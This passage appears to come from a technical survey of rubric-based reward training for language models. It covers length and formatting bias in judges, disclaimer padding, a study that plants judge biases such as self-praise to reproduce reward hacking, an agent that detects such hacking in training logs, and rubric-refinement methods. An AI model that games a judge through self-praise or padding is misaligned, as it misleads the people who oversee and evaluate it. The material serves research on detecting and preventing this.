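In these two subjects, the longer version scored slightly lower. In writing and dialogue it scored 4 to 12 points higher, but the researchers don't attribute this to the placement because the extra length could explain it. The samples are small, and the test changes position as well as length. A cleaner test would be to pad an answer with text that adds nothing, as Fein and colleagues did for reward models, and check whether a judge with a rubric scores it higher.

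Judges also differ in how highly they score long answers, even when they apply the same criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on the weighted sum made medical answers almost four times as long. Their coverage score rose by 17.7 points according to Doubao-lite, a model from the training judge's family, but by only 5.5 points according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the researchers limited the policy to shorter answers, coverage fell by 2.9 points under Doubao-lite and 1.7 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Doubao-lite may be rewarding length itself or accepting loose matches, which are easier to find in a longer text. Either way, giving a judge a rubric doesn't guarantee that it will ignore length.

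### Longer answers meet more criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the link between answer length and criteria met in the medical policy they trained with their stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They collected its answers to 500 prompts at eight checkpoints and compared each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt. This matters because a hard prompt can produce long answers that meet few criteria.

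| What the criterion checks | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 0.42 |
| Makes a specific claim | 0.37 |
| Lists certain items | 0.32 |
| Mentions a topic | 0.30 |
| Follows a style or format | 0.11 |
| **All presence criteria** | **0.53** |
| Contains no false statements | 0.07 |
| Avoids a particular fault | −0.09 |
| **All absence criteria** | **−0.01** |

Longer answers to the same prompt met more of the presence criteria, which require an answer to include something, but no more of the criteria that require it to avoid something. Presence criteria carried about 90% of the weight in these rubrics, so the total score also rose with length (a correlation of 0.51). These figures overstate how much the extra text itself raised the score, because length and score both increased during training and would have correlated anyway.

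Extra text also seems to add less to the score as answers get longer. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the untrained model wrote about 3,000 characters per medical answer and scored 26.6 for coverage. A policy trained with a limit on length wrote 6,800 characters and scored 30.4, and one trained with the normal limit wrote 11,700 and scored 32.1. The first 3,800 additional characters came with a gain of 3.8 points, and the next 4,900 with a gain of 1.7.

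For some tasks, a good answer has to be long. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which models describe detailed images, such as charts, app screens and crowded scenes. Its 1,038 reference descriptions average 770 words. Each image has about four essential facts, and a description that omits or misstates any of them scores zero. Otherwise, it is scored on about six further details that models often miss or misreport. A two-sentence description would fail on most of these images because it would leave out something essential. If longer descriptions scored higher on this benchmark, that would not be evidence of length bias.

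### What training did to length

Most of the rubric-trained policies for which lengths are available wrote much longer answers than before. The exception comes from *Health-SCORE*, in which Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) built a medical rubric that developers were meant to be able to reuse for new prompts. They took the physicians' criteria for one type of HealthBench task, working with health data such as lab results and clinical notes, and condensed them into 29 general criteria by grouping those that expressed the same principle. For each prompt, a language model selects the relevant criteria, 11.5 on average, and the reward is the average verdict on them. They trained Qwen3 models on this reward with GRPO. For comparison, they also trained on the physicians' original criteria and on five fixed qualities (accuracy, completeness, instruction-following, context awareness and communication).

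The first row of the table is the older reward model that Singhal and colleagues studied in 2023. The rest are rubric rewards.

| Training reward | Length before | Length after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, WebGPT questions | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2.3 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine, weaker judge | – | – | 4.1 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine, stronger judge | 2,086 characters | 5,778 characters | 2.8 |
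| Mahmoud and colleagues, science, weaker judge | – | – | 2.4 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, science, stronger judge | – | – | 1.6 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medicine, weighted sum | 3,000 characters | 11,700 characters | 3.9 |
| Yang and colleagues, five fixed qualities | 683 tokens | 601 tokens | 0.88 |
| Yang and colleagues, physicians' criteria | 683 tokens | 425 tokens | 0.62 |
| Yang and colleagues, reusable criteria | 683 tokens | 364 tokens | 0.53 |

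Replacing a reward model with a rubric doesn't stop answers from getting longer. Four of the five length increases under rubric rewards were larger than the one on WebGPT, though the models and prompts differ too much to say that rubrics lengthen answers more than the old reward models did.

In both subjects, answers grew more under the weaker judge. Mahmoud and colleagues kept the other training settings the same, so the judge probably caused the difference, although each result comes from one training run. A judge that accepts partial or loosely related content gives a policy more ways to raise its score by adding text. The increase also depended on the prompts. The medical policy trained with the stronger judge wrote 2.8 times as much as the untrained model on prompts like those in its training data, but 1.7 times as much on HealthBench prompts.

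### Why one study found shorter answers

One of the 29 reusable criteria is that a response should not be long, redundant or verbose, which probably explains part of why the answers became shorter. It can't explain all of it, because answers also became much shorter under the physicians' original criteria, which differ from prompt to prompt.

A similar criterion had much less effect in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Its researchers added a criterion to every medical rubric about answering the question and staying within its scope. This criterion made up 17% to 33% of a rubric's weight, but the average answer shrank only from 11,700 to 10,600 characters. In Yang and colleagues' reward, which counts all selected criteria equally, the criterion against long answers made up about 9% of the total for a typical prompt. The criterion's weight therefore doesn't explain why their answers shrank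 so much more.

The tasks explain this better. One of Yang and colleagues' prompts gives a short account of a child's ear infection and asks the model to rearrange it as a clinical note. The untrained model added advice on pain relief and examination findings that the user hadn't mentioned, such as a bulging eardrum, and scored −0.25. The trained model rearranged what the user had provided, in far fewer words, and scored 0.82. When the task is to reorganise existing information, extra text is often invented and the rubric penalises it, whereas a request for medical advice doesn't limit the response to what the user provided.

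Yang and colleagues also put the selected criteria, which discouraged long answers, into the policy's prompt during training. The policies in the other two studies had to learn everything from scores. Having the criteria in the prompt may also explain why the reasoning that Yang and colleagues' policy produced before its answer shrank from 536 to 422 tokens, even though the judge was never given the reasoning and so couldn't penalise its length directly. Or shorter answers may simply need less planning.

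Yang and colleagues used about 30 GPU-hours for all their training and evaluation, while Mahmoud and colleagues used more than 500, on faster processors, for each main run. Less training could explain why answers didn't grow in Yang and colleagues' study, but not why they shrank. Starting length doesn't explain the difference either, because their answers started at 683 tokens, roughly as long as the 3,000-character answers that nearly quadrupled in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

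None of these explanations has been tested directly, but the results do show that a policy can meet more criteria while writing less. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the reusable criteria, and it scored 34.5 out of 100 on the physicians' criteria for held-out health-data prompts. It scored 27.8 when the reward measured only whether it followed the user's instructions. They also report gains in accuracy and completeness for a 32-billion-parameter model. They caution that a shorter answer can still exploit the reward, for instance by using stock phrases that a judge readily credits.

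### Shorter answers without better ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether length was making the trained model's medical answers less appropriate. The researchers trained again on the weighted sum with the response limit halved from 8,192 tokens to 4,096. The average answer became 42% shorter, but appropriateness hardly changed (27.1 compared with 26.0). They conclude that length is a symptom of the damage, not its cause.

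This control is not decisive, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and the harm could have come with the first few thousand extra characters. The table lists several of the study's 4-billion-parameter medical policies by average length, including some trained with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

| Training | Length (characters) | Coverage | Appropriateness |
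|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| ProRubric, strong drift penalty | 3,300 | 28.4 | 53.6 |
| Weighted sum, strong drift penalty | 4,100 | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| ProRubric, milder drift penalty | 4,900 | 30.5 | 48.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| ProRubric | 9,800 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Implicit aggregation | 10,700 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Weighted sum | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
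| Weighted sum, milder drift penalty | 12,300 | 27.7 | 27.9 |

Every policy in the table whose answers averaged under 5,000 characters scored at least 48 for appropriateness, while the longer ones all scored below 37. Length may do harm up to a point, but we would also expect this pattern if the policies that changed least kept both the untrained model's good habits and its short answers.

Among the policies with longer answers, length is a poor predictor of appropriateness. ProRubric's answers were 3,000 characters longer than the half-limit policy's, yet scored almost 10 points higher for appropriateness. The half-limit policy and ProRubric with the milder drift penalty had the same coverage, and their answers were 6,800 and 4,900 characters long, but their appropriateness scores were 21 points apart. The difference in length seems too small to account for that gap, though the two policies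 also differed in their drift penalty.

Both policies also answered again with a limit of 2,048 tokens. A judge that saw no rubric preferred ProRubric's answers to the weighted-sum policy's in 83% of the medical comparisons it decided and 79% of the science ones. The limit caps the length of both policies' answers but doesn't make them equally long.

All of these reinforcement-learning runs already penalized long answers. An answer of more than 4,096 tokens lost up to 0.5 points on a reward scale of 0 to 1. The weighted-sum policy's answers averaged roughly 2,900 tokens, assuming about four characters per token, so most of their growth in length occurred below that threshold.

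### Checklists against a reward model

Viswanathan and colleagues came closest to directly comparing checklists with a reward model, because they trained the same policy on preferences from each. The table shows how much each kind of training raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, before and after correcting for length.

| Source of preferences | Gain before correction | Gain after correction |
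|---|---|---|
| Checklists | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| Skywork reward model | +11.3 | +5.3 |

Correcting for length removed 1.8 points of the checklist policy's gain and 6 points of the Skywork policy's, so checklist training benefited less in absolute terms from the judge's preference for longer answers. However, the checklist policy lost a larger share of its gain, two thirds compared with just over half for Skywork. After the correction, the policy trained with the reward model was still well ahead on these general requests, so longer answers don't fully explain its advantage.

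These win rates, though, don't measure answer length. The training also differed from that in the medical experiments because it used fixed pairs of answers, so the policy couldn't be repeatedly rewarded for generating longer ones.

A direct test would be to train the same policy with the same algorithm and prompts, once on a rubric reward and once on a current reward model, and measure answer length at each checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* all measured length, but none trained a policy on a reward model for comparison. The choice of reward model would matter, since some newer ones penalise long answers even when they are correct.

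### Charging for length

Another approach is to let answers grow but subtract points for length. OpenAI does this in HealthBench Professional, its 2026 benchmark of conversations with clinicians. The adjusted score is

$$S_{\text{adj}} = S - 0.0000294\,(L - 2000)$$

where $S$ is the rubric score, with 1 as full marks, and $L$ is the answer's length in characters. Every 1,000 characters cost 2.9 points out of 100, so an answer of 4,400 characters loses about 7. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, also penalises longer answers on HealthBench.

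The same length penalty would change the results of the training experiments considerably, although OpenAI chose the rate for a different benchmark. The weighted-sum policy's coverage would fall from 32.1 to 3.6, and the untrained model's from 26.6 to 23.7, so training would appear to have made the model much worse. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy would keep 5.6 of the 9.6 points it gained on HealthBench, where its score rose from 21.2 to 30.8 while its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

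A per-character penalty doesn't always favour the better policy. It would give the half-limit policy a score of 16.3 and ProRubric 12.1, even though ProRubric's answers were more appropriate.

If the length penalty were part of a training reward, it would discourage only text with little chance of meeting a criterion, so a policy could still raise its score with a good deal of speculative advice. If a HealthBench conversation had the median 11 criteria, all with equal positive weights, each would be worth about 9 points. The penalty for a 300-character paragraph is 0.9 points, so adding one would raise the score on average if it had more than about a 10% chance of meeting one more criterion. With 30 criteria, as in many RubricHub rubrics, the chance would have to exceed 26%.

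Like a yes/no criterion against errors, one against unnecessary text can't penalise an answer further once it has failed, however much longer it gets. This may be why the scope criterion in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shortened answers so little. The judge also applied the criterion unreliably, often penalising added detail whether or not the answer deserved to fail. It failed 54% of the untrained model's answers, and 82% of them after the researchers inserted extra terms from the rubric. But deleting an answer's key sentence raised the failure rate only to 57%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failures and considered about half of those on the original answers unwarranted, and two thirds of those on the answers with added detail.

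Some prompts need long answers, and a fixed penalty per character lowers the score of even a perfect one. At six characters per word, the average reference description in Wei and colleagues' image benchmark has about 4,600 characters and would lose nearly 8 points. The longest ones, at more than 3,400 words, would lose over 50. The 2,000-character allowance makes no difference in GRPO, because it adds the same amount to every reward in a group. The penalty per character still applies, and it is the same regardless of the task or the value of the text. A necessary warning that the rubric's writers forgot to list would lower the score as much as filler of the same length and earn no points.

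## Do rubrics reduce the pull of formatting and tone?

Presentation can earn reward under a rubric in two ways. A judge may give an answer credit for its layout or confident tone even though no criterion mentions them. Or a criterion may require headings, a disclaimer or a friendly tone, and the policy learns to include that feature whether or not it helps the reader.

Rubrics probably make it harder, but not impossible, to mislead judges. Policies trained on rubric rewards have learned to praise their own answers, and developers dealt with this partly by adding criteria against self-praise.

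### Judges with and without a rubric

In many of the RubricBench pairs that Zhang and colleagues collected, the worse answer looks better, for example because it is at least 1.5 times as long. Three reward models scored between 47% and 50% on the benchmark, no better than guessing. Judges did better with a rubric, especially a human-written one.

This doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from ignoring presentation, because the benchmark also includes pairs chosen for complex instructions or faulty reasoning, and a rubric can help with those too. A cleaner test would be to bold part of an answer, change nothing else, and compare how much the same judge's score rises with and without the rubric.

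Separate verdicts may help. Bold text can raise a yes/no verdict only by tipping the judge from "no" to "yes", so it should matter mainly for borderline criteria, whereas it can add a point to almost any answer marked from 1 to 10. Explicit aggregation should therefore be less exposed to presentation bias than implicit aggregation, although policies have also swayed yes/no verdicts.

### Planting a bias in the judge

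A real judge has several biases at once, and it is hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a known bias. Their training environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric from 0 to 1, and the other checks only for a chosen feature. The reward is

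$$R = S + 0.5\,b$$

where $S$ is the rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. They tested four features:

- **Wording:** particular words or phrases, such as "empower" in one set of runs and "feel free" in the other.
- **Tone:** a blessing or a polite, reassuring closing.
- **Format:** a fixed three-part structure.
- **Self-praise:** a statement that the answer is good or meets the user's needs.

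The bonus for self-praise is large enough to make the worst answer score highest. Suppose four answers to a prompt have rubric scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the last contains self-praise. The bonus raises its reward to 1.0, so GRPO gives it the largest advantage (+1.18, against +0.51 for the answer with the best rubric score). Once every answer in a group contains self-praise, the bonus cancels out, but by then the policy has already learned to include it.

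Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with one planted bias per run, on instruction-following prompts from the VerInstruct dataset and on HealthBench. They counted exploitation as starting at the step where the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the starting step that came up most often. The bonus thresholds correspond to the feature appearing in 16% to 24% of all answers.

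The table lists the six runs in which the policy exploited the bias. The last two columns give HealthBench scores for the HealthBench runs and scores on IFBench, an instruction-following test, for the VerInstruct runs.

| Planted preference | Training prompts | Exploitation began (step) | Score with planted bias | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | HealthBench | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Wording | HealthBench | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
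| Wording | VerInstruct | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most harm. Both self-praising policies finished well below the untrained model, which scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench. This harm could have gone unnoticed on a general chat benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge rewards some of the same habits, though a two-point difference could also be noise.

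The policy never exploited the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy rarely produced the relevant tone or formatting on those prompts, which would have left GRPO with little to reinforce.

### Why some biases are found sooner

Wang and colleagues explain the timing by how often a feature appears in good answers early in training. They calculated the odds that an answer scoring above 0.5 on the rubric has the feature, divided by the same odds for the remaining answers. The ratios for self-praise were 0.53 and 0.57, so good answers were less likely to contain it, and rewarding them would at first have discouraged it. The ratios for tone and wording were between 0.91 and 1.09.

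The order of the six runs fits this explanation fairly well, but six is a small sample. Wang and colleagues also say that the relationship held when they changed the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0, but the two settings they repeated don't support this when compared with each other. With both of the other bonuses, the wording bias on HealthBench had a lower ratio than the format bias on VerInstruct, so the policy should have found the wording bias later. It found the wording bias much earlier, at step 133 compared with 316 for the format bias when the bonus was 0.3, and at step 70 compared with 262 when it was 1.0. How often the untrained policy shows a feature may matter more than the ratio, which doesn't measure that.

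Once discovered, a habit spread faster if the policy could produce it easily. On HealthBench, the planted wording went from 20% to 60% of high-scoring answers in 18 steps. The three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. When asked directly to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded every time with the wording, at least 95% of the time with tone and self-praise, and 66% of the time with the format. A more capable policy might therefore exploit a preference for a complicated layout much faster.

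CHERRL adds the bonus outside the rubric score. It shows what a policy does when a judge has such a bias, but it can't show whether a rubric would have reduced the bias.

### Finding the start of exploitation in the logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for reward hacking in training logs. It receives the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not how much of each reward came from the bonus. The agent compares early and late answers, proposes a feature the policy may be exploiting, counts how often that feature appears, and searches for the training step at which it became common.

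The better version detected exploitation in all six runs, and its dates were off by 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the format run, where it gave step 383 instead of 301. Exploitation grew so gradually in that run that the 12 threshold combinations gave dates from 301 to 443. General coding agents also detected all six cases but dated them less accurately. A simpler monitor, which examined 16 checkpoints one at a time, missed three of the six.

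The agent was better at identifying when the exploitation occurred than what caused it. It described the planted tone as "meta-commentary padding" and listed the planted wording on HealthBench under "length inflation", although it cited the phrase "feel free" as evidence. A developer who relied on these labels might write a criterion against the wrong habit. The test also used only runs in which exploitation had occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

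### Criteria against self-praise

Self-praise also appears when no one has deliberately introduced a preference for it. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) used model-written rubrics to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. In early experiments, the model added remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" These remarks sometimes led the judge to mark criteria as met when they weren't.

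They responded in two ways. First, they trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect. They also found the trained judge harder to fool. Second, they added two criteria to every rubric. One requires an answer free of odd artefacts such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other requires a complete last sentence.

Their reward gives these criteria unusual force because an answer scores 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric has seven criteria plus the two new ones, all with equal weight, and self-praise leads the judge to credit two unmet criteria. With an averaged reward, the answer gains 2/9 and loses 1/9 for the self-praise, so it still gains 1/9 overall. With the all-or-nothing reward, the answer scores 0 as long as the judge notices the self-praise.

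He and colleagues say that the new criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. When they left the criteria out, the artefacts returned, along with overlong answers. They give examples but no counts, so we can't tell how common self-praise was before or how much of the improvement came from the better judge.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, collected their policy's answers with abnormally high rewards from early training runs, sorted them into recurring tricks, and wrote a "defence rubric" against those tricks for all later stages. Failing this rubric can cancel the points from everything else. They report that training became more stable and could run for longer, but they don't give figures for the defence rubric's effect.

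Both methods depend on somebody noticing the trick. A remark that the answer is perfect is easy to spot and rarely belongs in an answer, so a judge can penalise it without knowing the subject. Writing a criterion against a confident tone is harder, because confidence is a fault only when the evidence doesn't justify it.

### When the rubric asks for a style

Style and disclaimer criteria made up about a fifth of the weight in the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified. The table shows how the policy's success on these criteria changed with the stronger training judge. The last column multiplies each change by the criteria's share of the weight.

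| What the criterion checks | Share of weight (%) | Met before training (%) | Met after training (%) | Points added to the total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a style or format | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 | 0.6 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 | 2.9 |

The total score rose by 13.5 points, so disclaimer criteria accounted for more than a fifth of the gain, though they carried only about a twelfth of the weight. Style criteria contributed little. The policy already met over half of them, and they may vary more between prompts, whereas the same sentence about seeing a doctor fits almost any medical answer.

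A yes/no criterion gives no extra credit for a second disclaimer in the same answer. But the policy isn't given the rubric, so it can't reliably add disclaimers only where they are rewarded. If enough prompts reward a disclaimer and no rubric penalises an unnecessary one, adding a disclaimer to every answer raises the average reward. The classification doesn't show how often the policy did this.

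A rubric writer can limit the reward for style by giving it little weight. The rubric-writing prompt that Gunjal and colleagues used puts "nice-to-have style or extra depth" in the Optional category, which has the lowest weight in their explicit reward. The prompt also puts conciseness in that category, so a rubric written this way does little to discourage padding.

Some developers use rubrics to change a model's style. Huang and colleagues wrote one for a "plain narrative" voice, intended to make answers sound less preachy and less like AI. Its criteria include short, plain sentences, restrained emotion, concrete details and insights from lived experience. Its instructions also put stylistic authenticity above technical correctness.

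In one of their examples, the trained model was asked when in its life it had felt most alive, and it described a moment on a mountain as though it remembered it. The story may sound more human, but a language model has no such memory, and the rubric rewards the impression of lived experience whether or not the experience was real. The answer's opening, in which the alpine wind "ceased its whisper", is also not especially plain.

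This model improved by an average of 5.2 points across seven benchmarks, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following, but its score on IFEval, where programs check the answers, fell from 83.6 to 81.7. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) retested the model and similarly found that it had improved on several open-ended benchmarks, especially Arena-Hard-v2.0, but had become worse on IFEval and IFBench.

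A more appealing style could explain the gains on tests where a judge compares whole answers, but it wouldn't help on tests where a program counts words. However, the writing benchmarks are partly meant to measure style, and the model also improved on two other instruction-following tests in Huang and colleagues' own evaluation. They had noticed that training on creative tasks and strict constraints together could reduce performance, so the losses on IFEval and IFBench may come from that conflict rather than the style rubric.

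### Scores corrected for style

Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists with the reward model Skywork and also reported Arena-Hard scores corrected for style. The table shows how many points each policy gained.

| Source of preferences | Gain before correction | Gain with style control |
|---|---|---|
| Checklists | +3.3 | +5.6 |
| Skywork reward model | +3.8 | +7.5 |

Style control works like AlpacaEval's length correction but also adjusts for the number of headings, lists and bold passages. It can't remove the influence of a confident tone, self-praise or flattery, because it doesn't measure them.

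Both gains grew after the correction, so longer responses and heavier formatting don't seem to explain either policy's improvement on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval, correcting for length alone reduced both gains. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the benchmarks use different prompts and only Arena-Hard's correction includes formatting.

The correction added 2.3 points to the checklist policy's gain and 3.7 to Skywork's, which widened Skywork's lead from 0.5 points to 1.9. If checklists protected the policy from formatting bias better than the reward model did, the correction should have favoured the checklist policy. The lead is small enough that another training run might reverse it, but these figures don't support the claim that checklists resist formatting bias better than reward models do.

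Viswanathan and colleagues added one item on directness and tone to every checklist, so even a clear lead for the checklist policy might have come from that item alone.

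## Changing the rubric during training

Most rubrics stay the same throughout training while the policy's answers change. Once nearly every answer meets a criterion, that criterion no longer separates good answers from bad ones, so it contributes little to GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. The policy may also develop faults that the rubric's writers never saw. Adding criteria can cover these faults, whereas some other remedies only make the existing criteria harder to exploit.

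### How a fixed rubric ages

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked policies well past the point where training stopped helping. They trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult prompts whose rubrics were not used in training. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the score from Claude peaked at 67.5% and then fell by more than 21 points.

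Late in the medical run, the policy was earning about 98% of the maximum reward on its training prompts, which means few criteria can still have distinguished one answer from another. Much of that reward was probably undeserved. For 40% of all criteria on HealthBench-Hard, GPT-4o-mini gave credit where Claude did not. A better judge might therefore have restored some of the differences in reward between answers without any change to the rubric.

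### Adding criteria from new answers

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria while the policy trains. At each step, they do the following for every prompt:

1. The current policy writes eight answers, and so does a comparison model, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
2. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs. When it finds a useful difference that the rubric doesn't cover, it writes a new criterion with a weight.
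3. A further call merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge scores the policy's answers on the old and new criteria together.

Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds an irrelevant remark about solubility, another adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and both get full marks. The researchers treat the first addition as a fault and the second as a strength that the rubric does not reward. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion rewarding the second addition would reward a false claim.

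They justify the method with a bound on how far training can go wrong. Suppose an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. Then

$$\|g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}}\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_{\text{missing}}\|_1$$

Here $g_{\text{true}}$ and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ are the average training updates under the true quality and under the rubric, and $\|w_{\text{missing}}\|_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. If the missing criteria are worth 10 points in total and the new criteria recover 4 of those points, the bound falls by 40%. This assumes the new criteria are correct and have the right weights. A false criterion, such as the one about carbon dioxide, adds an error that the bound doesn't include.

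Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts with human-written rubrics of about 10 criteria each. They also tested the universal requirement that Viswanathan and colleagues added to every checklist. The table shows scores on held-out human rubrics and win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Training reward | Human rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
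|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| With the universal requirement | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| With criteria drawn from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| With new criteria, compared with the starting model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| With new criteria, compared with the previous policy | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

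Training on the human rubrics alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points, but the whole gain disappeared after correcting for length. The new criteria added another 7.6 to 8.6 points before the correction and 2.4 to 3.5 after it. The universal requirement raised the corrected win rate by almost as much (2.3 points) without any extra model calls, but it lowered the score on human rubrics and helped less on Arena-Hard.

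In a second experiment, on 1,864 science and mathematics prompts, the better variant raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 36.2% to 38.1%, or about four more correct answers out of 198.

The method can add a requirement that the rubric lacks. One new criterion requires an answer to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", which addresses padding, a problem many rubrics don't cover. But o3-mini can only write criteria about differences between the two answers. If both contain the same error, the comparison doesn't reveal it, and o3-mini is instructed not to introduce criteria from its own knowledge.

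Comparing the policy with the previous policy worked about as well as comparing it with the starting model, although the starting model should be better for catching faults that develop gradually, because one training step changes a policy very little. Much of the benefit may therefore come from ordinary variation between sampled answers.

*DR Tulu* (2025) applies evolving rubrics to deep research, in which a model searches the web before it answers. Its system prompt requires the model to support every non-trivial claim with retrieved evidence and to cite only snippets that a search returned. Developers have another reason to update a rubric for tasks like this, since someone writing criteria in advance may not know which facts the searches will find.

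### Telling excellent answers from very good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward's most damaging errors are those among the best answers. Training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If rewards and true quality both run evenly from 0 to 1 across the starting model's answers, the average quality after ideal training is

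$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

Here $q(u)$ is the true quality of answers with reward $u$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.05$, a reward that ranks every answer correctly gives an average quality of 0.95. Reversing the order of the worst half of the answers barely changes this average. Reversing the order of the best half lowers it to 0.55, barely better than the untrained model's 0.5. An error confined to the best tenth lowers it only to about 0.92.

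The argument assumes that equally good answers always get the same reward. It therefore leaves out length and presentation bias.

To help rubrics distinguish between strong answers, Zhang and colleagues collect answers from models stronger than the policy. They score these answers with the current rubric, then have GPT-4.1 compare the top two and add or refine criteria to separate them. They repeat this several times before training starts. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

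They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on the finished rubrics. GPT-4.1 compared the trained policies' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The last column shows how often the rubric ranked two Qwen3-8B answers in the same order as GPT-4.1 did, with ties counted as errors.

| Rubric | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, medicine | HealthBench score | Agreement on strong answers |
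|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| Refined on one pair from a weaker model | 33.5 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 42.2 |
| Refined on one pair from a stronger model | 36.8 | 26.5 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| Refined on four pairs from the stronger model | 38.7 | 31.4 | 33.5 | 49.2 |
| Refined on four pairs from several strong models | 39.7 | 34.4 | 35.1 | 47.9 |

Refining the rubric on better and more varied answers led to better policies. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because the rubric that produced the best policy agreed slightly less often with GPT-4.1 on strong answers. In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubric or on one refined with a single pair of answers peaked early and then declined. Policies trained on a rubric refined with four varied pairs declined much later.

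The method can supply missing facts and requirements from the stronger models' answers, but it is less suited to finding the policy's own faults, because two excellent answers seldom contain the mistakes that a weaker policy makes. In medicine, 16.7% of the changes to the rubrics required an answer to state or justify something explicitly, and only 6.6% added penalties or prohibitions. Comparing the weaker model's answers produced more of those penalties than comparing the stronger model's.

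### Hiding criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues keep the rubric fixed but ignore part of it at each training step. With 50% dropout, the training code removes a random half of a prompt's criteria from the reward but always keeps at least three. All answers to the prompt in that step are scored on the same remaining criteria, since scores based on different criteria would not be comparable. The judge still grades the full list in one call, so dropout requires no extra judging.

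Suppose answer A beats answer C by meeting one 6-point criterion, and answer B beats C by meeting six 1-point criteria. If dropout removes each criterion half the time, both leads average 3 points, but A's lead disappears on half the steps and B's on only one in 64. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the policy's progress towards shortcuts that satisfy a single criterion, even though the shortcut earns as much on average as the broader improvement. They present this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

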